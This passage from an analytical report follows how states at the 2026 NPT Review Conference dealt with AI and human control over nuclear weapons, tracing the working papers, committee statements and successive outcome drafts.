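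*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that 130 states took part, so nineteen is about one in seven. That proportion understates the support, because the two groups speak for many governments that did not raise the matter separately. The list also omits the Arab Group and the states that have joined or signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright, although Reaching Critical Will quotes both on AI or human control in the next paragraph. A country's absence is therefore weak evidence that it said nothing. Brazil, for example, is not on the list but had warned about AI in nuclear command in 2025.

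### What they asked people to control

The *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), delivered on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, expresses "grave concerns" about the expansion and modernisation of nuclear forces, including the risks of nuclear-weapon states integrating AI into their command, control and communication systems. It calls for "full and effective human control over these weapons pending their total elimination". The same paragraph opens by insisting that confidence-building and risk reduction are no substitute for disarmament. These states see human control as an interim duty of the nuclear-weapon states that does not count towards their disarmament obligation under Article VI.

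The African Group aligned itself with that statement but went further in its own. In *Statement on behalf of the African Group*, Ibrahim (2026), Nigeria's ambassador to the UN, expressed serious concern about "any attempt" to bring AI into "managing" nuclear weapons. Read broadly, that would include software that schedules maintenance. Ibrahim also specified that nuclear-weapon states "must maintain" full and effective human control, and extended the demand beyond the weapons to "their delivery systems". Reaching Critical Will's summary gives the same wording for both groups, which hides these differences.

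The table lists the demands for control. The entries for Guterres, the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group are based on their own texts. The rest are based on Reaching Critical Will, which quotes the Arab Group and the TPNW states but paraphrases Mexico, Sri Lanka and Guyana.

| Speaker | Who controls | What they control | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres | "Humanity" | The use of nuclear weapons | Until their elimination |
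| Non-Aligned Movement | People, with "full and effective" control | Nuclear weapons | Until their total elimination |
| African Group | People, with "full and effective" control that nuclear-weapon states must maintain | Nuclear weapons and their delivery systems | Until their total elimination |
| Arab Group | People, with "full" control | Nuclear arsenals | Until their total elimination |
| TPNW states | People, with "full" control and oversight | Command, control and communications of nuclear weapons and delivery systems | Not stated in the quoted passage |
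| Mexico | Human beings | Nuclear weapons | As long as they exist |
| Sri Lanka | People, with "meaningful" control | Nuclear weapons, including command, control and communication systems | At all times |
| Guyana | People, with control and oversight | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |

The most important disagreement was over what humans should control. The Non-Aligned Movement saw the danger in the command system but asked for human control over the weapons. The TPNW states and Sri Lanka asked for human control over the command system, which would cover early warning and the transmission of orders as well as the decision to launch. The TPNW states' wording closely follows General Assembly resolution 80/23, including its pairing of "control" with "oversight". Mexico had proposed that resolution, but in the debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's paraphrase,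 it asked only that humans keep control of the weapons.

The African Group's addition of "delivery systems" leaves unclear how long human control must last, and none of the speakers is reported to have addressed this. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so in flight it is outside human control, with or without AI. If control must last until the warhead reaches its target, much of every existing arsenal would not comply, and neither would Russia's autonomous Poseidon drone. Poseidon would comply if control ends with the launch order, but the addition would then apply mainly to launch equipment and the crews who operate it.

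None of the wordings defines "full", "effective" or "meaningful". A government could claim full control because an officer monitors a screen, while critics could object that the officer has no real control with only three minutes to decide and no way to check the software. The 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States specified the stages at which people had to be involved, in "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. No speaker in the table used that language, although it came from the states whose agreement they needed.

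The time limits serve different purposes. The clause about elimination, which Guterres and the three large groups all used, avoids implying that nuclear weapons are acceptable as long as people supervise them properly. Sri Lanka's "at all times" would also rule out an automated system that a government switches on only in a crisis, when it would be most tempted to hand decisions to machines.

Reaching Critical Will reports no demand for human control from Thailand, Malta or Kenya. Thailand warned that AI in nuclear systems "risks an unintended, automated escalation", and called this "a gamble humanity cannot afford". Its position had hardly changed since 2025, when it spoke of "catastrophic escalation". Malta linked AI-enabled command systems to hypersonic missiles and said both had raised the risk of catastrophe, through intent as well as miscalculation. The link is reasonable, since fast,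 manoeuvrable missiles can shorten the time for a decision and so make automated advice more attractive.

Kenya came closest to suggesting a process, calling for an "inclusive, transparent, and multilateral dialogue" to ensure that states govern these technologies responsibly and in line with international law. An inclusive and multilateral dialogue would rule out leaving the subject to the private meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. Neither Kenya nor Guterres is reported to have said where the dialogue should take place or what it should produce.

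### The disputes that took most of the attention

The nuclear-weapon states and their allies spent much of the debate on other disputes. The first began before the debate opened, when the United States objected to Iran's election as one of the conference's vice-presidents. Australia, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, which also spoke for France and Germany, supported the objection. The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran months earlier. Lennon reports that the objectors eventually agreed to dissociate themselves from the decision without calling for a vote. Over the next three days, Russia and China condemned the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the United States accused Iran of violating its safeguards obligations, and Iran and the Gulf Arab states argued over whether the attackers had used Gulf territory.

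A group of 43 states condemned Russia's drone strike on the Chernobyl plant and its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Russia alleged that people in London and Paris had considered transferring elements of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, but Britain and Ukraine denied this. The United States described the expiry of New START as a chance to negotiate a broader agreement covering China's arsenal and Russia's newer weapons. Russia replied that the United States had rejected a Russian offer of voluntary limits, and China dismissed the proposed talks as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the state with the largest arsenal.

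The fourth dispute was over nuclear sharing, NATO's arrangement for basing American nuclear weapons in allied countries. NATO members called it consistent with the treaty, while the African and Arab groups, China and Iran opposed it. Many of these NATO members also condemned Russia for placing nuclear weapons in Belarus. France defended an increase in its arsenal and "forward deterrence", its new plan for closer nuclear cooperation with European partners.

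### The opening positions of the five nuclear-weapon states

The speakers' list in the United Nations' *(2nd meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) shows that Britain and France spoke on the afternoon of the opening day, so they probably wrote their statements before they heard Guterres. China, Russia and the United States spoke on 29 April, towards the end of the debate, as the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon* also shows. They did not answer him, although they had two days to do so.

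Doughty, a minister of state at the Foreign Office, gave the British position in *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*. He criticised Russia's "novel nuclear systems" and China's opaque expansion, but did not mention AI, quantum technology or emerging technologies. He came closest when he said that Britain, as chair of the forum of the five nuclear-weapon states, had used the forum's meetings to promote practical measures to reduce risks, which he did not list. He also supported American proposals for multilateral talks on strategic stability, the effort to keep any nuclear power from gaining by striking first.

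France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026) likewise contains nothing on AI or other emerging technologies. The minister promised that France would support "measures to reduce strategic risks" when it took over the chair of the five-state forum in the summer but, like Doughty, did not repeat the 2022 promise to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions. In a right of reply, France said that under forward deterrence it would not share the final decision, or the planning or execution of a strike, with its partners, and would not transfer any control over the weapons. That reply addresses Articles I and II, which concern which government controls a weapon, not whether its leader relies on a machine.

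Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, spoke for the United States. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) said Washington wanted an outcome that supported multilateral arms control talks, endorsed measures to reduce risk, and called for more transparency, including discussions of each nuclear-weapon state's national report. He said the United States had sent Russia and China proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. He ended by urging that the treaty regime be ready for the challenges of today "and those of tomorrow", but did not name any technology among them.

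The American silence has two possible explanations. The Trump administration had objected in autumn 2025 to what it saw as a drive for global governance of AI, and may not have wanted to encourage one at the NPT. It had also neither withdrawn nor reaffirmed the 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop", so its delegates may have had no current policy to state. Nothing in Yeaw's text favours either explanation.

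China's silence is harder to explain. Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, listed many steps to prevent nuclear war. He called for a treaty or political statement on no first use, asked the five states to reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war, and said they should not target nuclear weapons at any country. He mentioned China's arms control white paper of November 2025 but not its passage on human control. He also did not repeat the affirmation Xi made with Biden in 2024, which would have answered Guterres almost exactly and committed China to nothing new. He spent much of the speech attacking an unnamed major power, plainly the United States, and recalling a joint understanding with Washington may not have suited that message.

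Belousov (2026) opened *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* by reading out a message from President Vladimir Putin. Neither the message nor the rest of the speech deals with AI or emerging technologies. Belousov did make one remark relevant to the request that the treaty evolve, saying that on disarmament "the only international legal benchmark for us is the Treaty itself". A government with that view has little reason to accept new obligations on AI through a conference text, since the treaty contains none. The speech was not a full account of Russian policy, as Belousov referred delegates to Russia's national report and working papers for more detail on its complaints against Western states.

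Speakers in a general debate have a few minutes and choose the subjects that matter most to their governments, so silence on human control does not imply opposition. Three of these governments had suggested in 2022 that a Review Conference endorse it. Still, a delegation that wanted a sentence on the subject had no new statement from any of the five to quote. It had to rely on the 2022 paper and the 2024 understanding, neither of which included Russia.

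Risk reduction offered the most promising way to include AI in a text. Britain, China, France and the United States all spoke in favour of reducing nuclear risks in some form, and the 2022 pledge had listed human control alongside crisis communication and other risk-reduction measures. A drafter could place AI under this heading without asking the four states to accept a new category of obligation. But the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group had raised AI immediately after warning that risk reduction could not replace disarmament, so they were likely to resist a text that appeared to treat it as a substitute.

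### Japan, Germany and South Korea

Japan, Germany and South Korea depend on American nuclear protection, so they have an interest in how the United States commands its arsenal. None of the three is on Reaching Critical Will's list, but the list has gaps, so they may still have raised the subject. The summary reports only their remarks on other issues. Japan wanted the conference to reaffirm commitment to the treaty and discuss transparency in more depth, and defended itself against a Chinese accusation that it was seeking to have nuclear weapons deployed on its territory. Germany argued that Russia's war and nuclear rhetoric had made NATO's deterrence more necessary than ever. South Korea called on Russia to end its military cooperation with North Korea and supported a treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons.

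## Working papers, committee statements and side events

Germany, Japan and South Korea had taken a written position on AI a year before the conference, as members of the Stockholm Initiative. The group's recommendations on AI are among the most specific from any states. Main Committee I began work on disarmament on 30 April, and many of its speakers said more about AI there than they had in the general debate. On 1 May, France, the United Kingdom and the United States restated their 2022 pledge on human control, this time naming AI. Most of the proposals were for the nuclear-weapon states to make declarations or hold discussions, and none would limit the software a government may use in its command system.

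### The Stockholm Initiative's recommendations

Reaching Critical Will reports that the Initiative submitted a working paper on emerging technologies (WP.34) to the conference and referred to it in the general debate. The Initiative had argued its case in detail at the last preparatory meeting in *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025), which addressed its recommendations to the 2026 Review Conference. Fourteen states signed the 2025 paper. Nine of them are NATO members or American allies in Asia, and the others are Argentina, Ethiopia, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Switzerland. Argentina voted against General Assembly resolution 80/23 about seven months later, so a government could reject that resolution and still support a milder request for human control.

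The diagnosis covers three technologies. AI could lead officers to misread a situation because of design flaws, biased data or algorithms, misuse, or the way software behaves in a complicated crisis. A cyberattack could falsify warning signals and wrongly persuade leaders that an attack is imminent. Anti-satellite weapons could disable satellites that command systems use for early warning, navigation and communications. These dangers can combine, because AI that analyses warning data is only as reliable as the satellites and networks that supply it.

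The Initiative made nine recommendations. Four of them ask all parties, or all parties and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, to learn and share more:

- The parties should become more aware of the risks and benefits, and states with and without nuclear weapons should discuss how to reduce vulnerabilities.
- All parties, especially the technically advanced ones, should explore how the technologies could help disarmament and non-proliferation, for instance in verification.
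- The parties should support education and training, with particular attention to young people and underrepresented communities.
- All parties, in particular the nuclear-weapon states, should report regularly on the steps they are taking or planning to reduce risks from these technologies.

A fifth recommendation is that the parties discuss how cyber tools, AI and space technology could improve the IAEA's work. A sixth is that all states, especially those with major space capabilities, observe the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

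The remaining three recommendations are for the nuclear-weapon states alone. These states should discuss with one another, and with the other parties, how emerging technologies affect their command systems and decisions, and should promise not to attack or interfere with each other's command systems. Those that have not yet done so should carry out "fail-safe reviews", independent examinations of whether their weapons and related systems are safe, secure and reliable. They should also commit, or recommit, to "maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons".

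That last formula is narrower than the Initiative's position elsewhere in the paper. There, its members wanted people to control decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use, which would include a decision to treat a warning as genuine. They also wrote that decisions on "deployment or employment" must always remain with humans, and deployment includes moving weapons into position long before anyone considers firing them. The recommendation mentions neither kind of decision. In it, the members welcome both the 2022 pledge by three nuclear-weapon states and the Biden–Xi understanding of 2024, though only the pledge extends to warning and advice. The fourteen governments may have chosen the narrow wording because China had already accepted something close to it.

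The promise not to interfere with command systems would probably have been the hardest to keep. A satellite that helps direct nuclear forces may also guide conventional ones, and an enemy in a conventional war would want to disable it. The Initiative did not suggest how governments should separate the two uses or how anyone would detect a violation.

### The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative and other working papers

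The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, another group of twelve non-nuclear-weapon states, submitted WP.32, *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference*, dated 25 March 2026. The paper consists mostly of sentences in which "the Conference" encourages, reaffirms or calls for something, so a drafter could copy them into an outcome document. It does not mention AI or quantum technology, but the eighth of its eleven subjects for further work on risk reduction is "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities".

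The phrase resembles one from the previous conference. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, a study from King's College London, quotes a 2022 draft in which the nuclear-weapon states would have committed to "better understand and minimize" such vulnerabilities as they relate to nuclear weapons, and to refrain from certain actions involving the technologies. The quotation apparently comes from an earlier version of the draft that Russia blocked. The blocked version contained only a promise of dialogue. WP.32 leaves out the promise of restraint and does not specify who should minimize the vulnerabilities.

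The group's membership may explain the caution. Its members include Mexico, which had proposed resolution 80/23, and Nigeria, which delivered the African Group's demand for human control of weapons and delivery systems, as well as the NATO members Germany, Poland and Türkiye. They are likely to agree only on limited wording about AI. Other measures on the same list do not mention AI but would reduce some of its dangers, particularly taking weapons off high alert, setting up crisis-proof communication lines and reducing "entanglement" between nuclear and conventional weapons.

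The conference received at least 71 numbered working papers. None of the titles from WP.1 to WP.15 in UNODA's list (2026) mentions AI or emerging technologies. The closest in subject is WP.12, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict*, from a group of states. Australia told Main Committee I that this paper and WP.32 set out many options, such as missile launch notifications, new hotlines and further discussion of doctrine. Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland proposed in WP.7 that the nuclear-weapon states report on their disarmament obligations and then answer questions in person. The nuclear-weapon states' papers include Britain's WP.8 and WP.9, on peaceful uses and nuclear regulation, and WP.5, on Australian submarines, which Britain and the United States submitted with Australia. The last two papers on UNODA's list cover North Korea (WP.70) and making disarmament irreversible (WP.71).

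The International Committee of the Red Cross also submitted a paper on risk reduction. In the general debate, it said that reducing the risk of nuclear use was a humanitarian imperative.

### Three nuclear-weapon states name AI

The United Kingdom spoke in Main Committee I on 1 May for itself, France and the United States. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee I* (2026), the three states reaffirmed their commitment to human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They added that the ultimate decision "should never be delegated to artificial intelligence".

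None of the three had mentioned human control in its national statement in the general debate. Delegates could now cite a statement by the Trump administration, which settled the doubt over whether the 2022 commitment was still US policy.

The first sentence repeats the 2022 pledge almost word for word and still covers warning and advice. The second mentions AI but applies only to the final decision, so using it alone would drop the commitment on everything that happens before that decision. The three governments also proposed practical measures, including a system for notifying one another of ballistic missile and space launches and better monitoring of nuclear tests, but proposed none for AI.

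Britain went slightly further in its national statement to the committee. It promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" emphasises the elected leader's authority. The promise also leaves Britain free to use AI within those systems. France and the United States did not mention the subject again in their national statements.

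The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), published on 6 May, does not mention AI or other emerging technologies. China again called for a treaty on no first use and asked the five nuclear-weapon states to keep implementing their 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war. It had now passed up two opportunities to repeat Xi's affirmation with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

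### Other speakers in Main Committee I

Six of the first fifteen speakers that day mentioned AI, and Colombia, New Zealand and Spain referred to emerging or novel technologies in general terms.

Costa Rica made the fullest argument. It told the committee that AI in nuclear command shortens decision time, adds risks of miscalculation and weakens human oversight. It argued that human control over nuclear use is already "a legal obligation", because international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, requires human beings to make decisions that affect people's lives and dignity. If so, the obligation does not depend on an outcome document, and it also applies to the four nuclear-armed states that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. However, Costa Rica did not cite a particular rule, and the three nuclear-weapon states presented human control as their own commitment.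 Costa Rica also asked the conference to agree on "concrete" measures where emerging technologies and nuclear risk meet, but did not suggest any.

South Korea wanted all five nuclear-weapon states to make or reaffirm a commitment to human control "and involvement" in decisions on nuclear use. It noted that 63 states had endorsed this at a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI and that the Stockholm Initiative had submitted it in a working paper. Belgium listed "meaningful human involvement in nuclear decision making" among the proposals it considered ready for use, along with better communication channels and wider notification of missile launches, but did not mention AI. Both countries depend on American nuclear protection and used the word "involvement" from the 2022 pledge. This suggests that wording close to the three states' own could win support from their allies.

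Chile, speaking through an interpreter, expressed concern about the use of AI in the "management" of nuclear weapons and called for effective human control over the weapons and their delivery systems. It was asking for more than WP.32, which it co-sponsored, and for nearly the same thing as the African Group had. Palestine treated AI as part of the modernisation of arsenals, which it considers a violation of commitments under the NPT. On that view, a promise of human control would not be enough, because the objection is to any improvement of the weapons.

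### AI in safeguards and verification

The Stockholm Initiative gave as much space to the benefits of these technologies as to their dangers. Its 2025 paper describes software that searches satellite and sensor data for signs of undeclared nuclear activity, detects anomalies for IAEA inspectors and automates parts of their work. AI could also model the effects of different arsenal cuts, and remote sensors could send data in real time, reducing the need for on-site inspectors.

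The Initiative lists satellites' "precise tracking of nuclear facilities and missile movements" as a benefit. This tracking would help verify a treaty, but it would also help a state target another's mobile launchers. The 2025 paper does not discuss this conflict, and none of its recommendations would restrict such tracking.

Main Committees II and III, which deal with safeguards and peaceful uses, were the natural places to raise the subject, and began work on 4 May. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 4* (2026) describes the first week of Main Committee II as dominated by nuclear sharing, fears that more states may seek nuclear weapons, and accusations among the states at the centre of those disputes. Its short editorial summary does not mention AI, but a speech on AI in inspections could easily have gone unnoticed that week. The Stockholm Initiative's paper therefore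 remains the best evidence that states wanted the conference to consider these uses.

### Side events

Research institutes and campaign groups hold side events at a Review Conference, usually over lunch, where delegates can question specialists. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security held one called "Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Weapon Risks" on 5 May. The speakers were Igor Moric, Tamara Patton, Sébastien Philippe and Zia Mian.

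The Princeton group's announcement, printed by Reaching Critical Will, describes a race to develop AI, continuous global sensors, missile defences and systems in outer space. The group argued that this race could lead governments to adopt riskier nuclear postures and make nuclear war more likely. It presented its research as a basis for a shared scientific understanding that all states are vulnerable, which might give nuclear-armed states a reason to accept restraint and reductions. The announcement does not report any results.

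Even so, the choice of technologies points to a danger that a promise of human control would not address. Better sensors and missile defences could make a government fear for its retaliatory forces and put them on higher alert or build more weapons, even if humans made every decision. Reducing that danger would require restraint in deploying sensors and defences, or arms control, which is much more to ask for than a sentence about AI. China came closest to asking for it in Main Committee I, when it urged the "relevant country", evidently the United States, to stop developing missile defences that China considers destabilising.

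Open Nuclear Network (2026), a research organisation based in Vienna, also contributed to other groups' side events, on topics including emerging technologies. Its own events covered subjects such as North Korea's programme, nuclear disinformation and the future of the NPT. The United Kingdom and the United States presented their national reports at side events, where other delegations could ask how the two countries control their arsenals.

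### Quantum computing

There is no sign that any government took up quantum computing after Guterres named it, although the evidence covers only part of the conference. Neither the first fifteen speeches in Main Committee I on 1 May nor China's statement to the committee mentions it. Reaching Critical Will's account of what states said about emerging technologies in the general debate refers to AI and hypersonic missiles but not to quantum technology, and the Princeton announcement does not list it either. The two papers by the Stockholm Initiative and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, from April 2025 and March 2026, also omit it, but both predate Guterres's remarks.

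This search covered fewer than a third of the 53 speakers listed for the 1 May meeting and fewer than half of the 71 or more working papers. The committees' subsidiary bodies, where states discuss particular issues in more detail, were closed to civil society, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 3* (2026). Delegations could have raised quantum computing in the remaining statements and papers or in the closed sessions, but it would be surprising if many did, because Guterres proposed nothing specific on the subject.

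### What the proposals would have required

| Proposal | Made by | Who would have to act | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Stockholm Initiative, South Korea | The five nuclear-weapon states | A declaration |
| Do not interfere with other states' nuclear command systems | Stockholm Initiative | The five nuclear-weapon states | A declaration that would restrict military operations |
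| Discuss how technology affects command systems and decisions | Stockholm Initiative | The five, with one another and with other parties | Information exchange |
| Report on steps to reduce technological risks | Stockholm Initiative | All parties, especially the five | Information exchange |
| Carry out fail-safe reviews | Stockholm Initiative | Those of the five that have not done so | Technical checks within each country |
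| Minimize vulnerabilities from disruptive technologies | Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative | Not specified | Further work on possible measures |
| Agree on measures for emerging technologies and nuclear risk | Costa Rica | The conference | Negotiation during the conference |

The declaration on human control was the easiest of these to agree to. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had just repeated it, and China had agreed to a similar one with the United States in 2024. Only Russia had no earlier statement of this kind to draw on. But nobody could check whether a government kept its word, and the narrow version would change little in practice.

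Exchanging information would require more from the five nuclear-weapon states. Their reports could explain which functions they keep free of AI and how officers check its output. China told Main Committee I that transparency should be voluntary and that no single approach suits every nuclear-weapon state, so it was unlikely to accept a common reporting format. The three Western nuclear-weapon states were more open and supported a session in each review cycle where all five would discuss their national reports with other parties, which could then ask about AI. This was arguably the most useful proposal for anyone concerned about AI, although its sponsors did not design it for that purpose.

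None of the proposals included a technical limit of the kind Kimball wants, such as keeping warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. None called for a new treaty or a permanent forum on AI and nuclear weapons. The outcome document of a UN Youth4Disarmament event in October 2025 had called on governments to set up a working group on emerging technologies and nuclear risk within existing bodies, with the NPT review cycle as one option. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University after the conference, found that a wide range of parties had been interested in addressing the risks of AI, but this interest had produced few measures a government could carry out.

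### Whether risk reduction makes nuclear weapons seem normal

Some governments distrust risk-reduction measures in general. In the general debate, Rwanda asked whether states were managing nuclear risks or normalising them. Nepal objected that ideas such as "responsible possession" prolong a dangerous status quo and are "neither acceptable nor legitimate". These governments fear that a nuclear-weapon state will promise hotlines, safety reviews and human control, present itself as a responsible owner and put off disarmament indefinitely.

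How the nuclear-weapon states describe human control lends some support to this objection. The 2022 pledge appeared in a paper on "responsible practices", and the three states repeated it on 1 May, soon after saying that nuclear weapons should deter aggression for as long as they exist. The United States ended its national speech that day with a promise of "responsible behavior as a nuclear weapons state". Fail-safe reviews are especially open to the objection, since a government that has certified its arsenal as safe and reliable has a new argument for keeping it. Palestine rejected the distinction between responsible and irresponsible owners because it considers the weapons' existence irresponsible.

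The usual defence of risk reduction is that a false alarm could start a war tomorrow, while disarmament will take years even if negotiations begin at once. Australia told the committee that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament but has helped prevent nuclear use for decades. Colombia accepted that such measures work temporarily but insisted that they do not replace the duty to eliminate nuclear weapons. Costa Rica demanded human control and added that managing risk does not cancel the obligation to disarm. The Stockholm Initiative conceded that work on emerging technologies does not directly implement Article VI and claimed only that such work plays a supporting role.

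This reply is convincing about the measures themselves. Refusing to ask for human control would not bring disarmament closer, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which is as critical of the nuclear-weapon states as anyone, also asks for human control. The reply is less convincing about how governments might use the measures. A nuclear-weapon state gives up nothing by accepting a sentence that says risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament if the rest of the text contains no disarmament commitments. WP.32 offers a better safeguard. It would have the nuclear-weapon states report in 2028 on both risk reduction and cuts in their arsenals, and the 2030 Review Conference would then assess progress, making it harder for progress on one to conceal a lack of progress on the other.

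## The human-control paragraph in the first three drafts, 6 to 20 May

Between 6 and 17 May, Do Hung Viet circulated three drafts of the outcome document. All three called for human control, and the second and third also mentioned AI. The second draft apparently narrowed the demand from control over nuclear weapons to control over decisions to use them. Russia reportedly opposed the language on AI, but the report of its objection does not give reasons. On 19 May the conference closed its meetings to observers, when the open debate was still far from reaching the paragraph.

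### The zero draft, 6 May

Do Hung Viet issued the zero draft in the second week, whereas delegates in 2022 waited until the final week for a comparable text. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026) counts 16 preambular and 91 operative paragraphs in the zero draft, compared with 289 paragraphs in the failed draft of 2022. The short text gave the Main Committees something to amend early but left little room for detail on any one subject.

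According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), the draft called for "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times". This was close to the Non-Aligned Movement's demand for "full and effective" control. The draft's wording covered more than the decision to launch, since a government also has to control weapons in storage, on alert and in transit. But it did not specify who had to maintain control or what would make that control effective, and it did not mention AI.

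An unofficial comparison of the drafts, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, gives the whole paragraph and numbers it 61. The comparison is anonymous and appears on the website of the AI model Claude, where it is labelled unverified. It would be a poor source on its own, but its quotations from other paragraphs, on Iran, nuclear sharing and New START, match those printed by the Arms Control Association almost word for word, and the two agree on the numbers of nearby paragraphs.

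The paragraph's second half dealt with the risks of emerging technologies. The United Nations confirms that the text named two such risks: "entanglement of conventional and strategic forces" and "interference in communications and command and control".

Forces are entangled when conventional and nuclear weapons depend on the same satellites, bases or launchers. A country that destroys a satellite to disrupt its enemy's conventional bombing may also blind the enemy's nuclear warning system, and the enemy may mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. AI could make such mistakes more likely if software picks targets faster than planners can check what else those targets are used for. Human control over nuclear weapons would not prevent the targeting mistake, because the software would be choosing targets for conventional weapons.

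Interference includes jamming a radio link, breaking into a network or, as the Stockholm Initiative had warned, falsifying data in a warning system. This part of the paragraph therefore covered dangers that can arise even when a person makes every nuclear decision.

The draft called on the parties to work towards agreed measures but did not ask anyone to stop either practice. The comparison adds a call for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" on human control. The Stockholm Initiative had wanted the nuclear-weapon states to go much further and promise not to attack or interfere with one another's command systems. The paragraph did not mention quantum computing, although Guterres had named it together with AI.

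### Reactions to the zero draft

The Arms Control Association reports that many states supported the sentence on human control. Several thought the draft did too little to address AI in nuclear command systems and the effect of emerging technologies on hostile nuclear powers in a crisis. Several also wanted to add that nuclear-weapon states must ensure effective human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons.

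That amendment would have said who was responsible. Under the zero draft, all 191 parties would have called for human control without telling the five nuclear-weapon states to do anything. But the amendment's duty covered only decisions on use. It would have strengthened the text if added to the existing sentence, but if it replaced that sentence, the text would no longer have covered anything except those decisions.

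The Arms Control Association does not name the delegations. The amendment resembles earlier proposals by South Korea and the Stockholm Initiative, and the African Group had insisted that nuclear-weapon states "must maintain" control. These three are the most likely supporters, but their earlier statements do not prove that they proposed this amendment.

Sethi and Samudra (2026), in a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, write that proposals for human control over nuclear command, control and communications "initially enjoyed unusually broad support". The zero draft's sentence on human control covered only the weapons, and it mentioned command and control only as something an enemy might interfere with. A delegation could therefore welcome the paragraph as progress and still want human control over the software that processes warnings.

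AI was not among the main disputes at this stage, and the comments on it were mostly requests to say more. Reaching Critical Will's *Ripping Out the Roots of the Atomic Bomb*, published as delegates finished their first reading, lists nuclear sharing, nuclear testing, the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and the TPNW among the chief sticking points on disarmament. The United States called several elements of the paragraphs on testing "problematic", and it and its NATO allies resisted the expression of concern about nuclear sharing. The United States also objected to a paragraph on the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, while Iran protested at being singled out over safeguards.

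### Rev.1, 13 May

Do Hung Viet circulated Rev.1 on the evening of 13 May, telling delegates it was their "best chance for consensus". The human-control paragraph was now number 60. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that the paragraph referred to emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", after several states had pressed for stronger language.

This was a limited gain for those states. The new words went into the sentence about risks and possible measures, which made AI the main subject of future discussions. They did not add AI to the sentence on human control, so a government could have accepted the paragraph without agreeing to keep AI out of any part of its command system.

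The comparison shows a second change, which would matter more if confirmed. The zero draft referred to human control over nuclear weapons, but the comparison quotes Rev.1 as calling for human control "and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". According to the comparison, Rev.1 also has the conference welcome the nuclear-weapon states' statements to that effect. The Arms Control Association does not mention either change, so both remain unconfirmed.

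If the comparison is right, Rev.1 adopted the proposed amendment's subject, decisions on use, but still did not require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure human control over them. The sentence would then have become narrower, although states had asked for a stronger one. It would also no longer have supported the African Group's demand for control over delivery systems, because a missile in flight is still a nuclear weapon, but the decision to use it has already been made.

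The word "involvement" came from the pledge that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had repeated on 1 May. Rev.1 apparently borrowed the word but left out the rest of the formula, which covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision. Its commitment was therefore weaker than the one those three states had repeated at the same conference twelve days earlier. It was closer to the Biden–Xi affirmation of 2024, which covers only the decision. This may have been deliberate, since China was more likely to accept a text based on the 2024 wording.

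Welcoming the states' own statements had a drawback too, since Russia had none on record. Governments that distrust talk of "responsible" nuclear powers might also have disliked praising those powers for promising to control their weapons. According to the comparison, Rev.1 said two paragraphs earlier that risk reduction could not replace the elimination of nuclear weapons, which would have partly addressed that concern.

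The Arms Control Association places the human-control paragraph, paragraph 60, in the section on Article VI and reports objections to several other paragraphs there. China objected to paragraph 55, which called on the five nuclear-weapon states to make future arms control multilateral. The United States and Russia opposed paragraph 59, on no-first-use declarations. France and the United States rejected even a factual reference to the TPNW in paragraph 73. The Association reports no objection to paragraph 60.

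On 14 May, while delegates were commenting on Rev.1, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. According to the Arms Control Association, they made no progress on the nuclear issues facing the conference. Asked what Xi had committed to, Trump said he did not "want to say anybody committed". Renewing the 2024 affirmation would have given the paragraph fresh support from two of the five nuclear-weapon states.

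### Rev.2, 17 May

The three Main Committees finished on 15 May without agreed recommendations, and Do Hung Viet circulated Rev.2 two days later. Elbahtimy quotes it as calling for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and says it also sought to reduce the risks of AI. Rev.2 added "full", so it used both of the Non-Aligned Movement's adjectives. The paragraph is number 59 in the second version of the comparison, also titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, which is consistent with the removal of the no-first-use paragraph just before it. A reader commenting on Elbahtimy's article also noted that removal.

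According to the comparison, the sentence still applied only to decisions to employ nuclear weapons. In that case, the word "full" would have changed little. A president who alone decides whether to launch already has full control over the decision, even if he does not control the information he receives.

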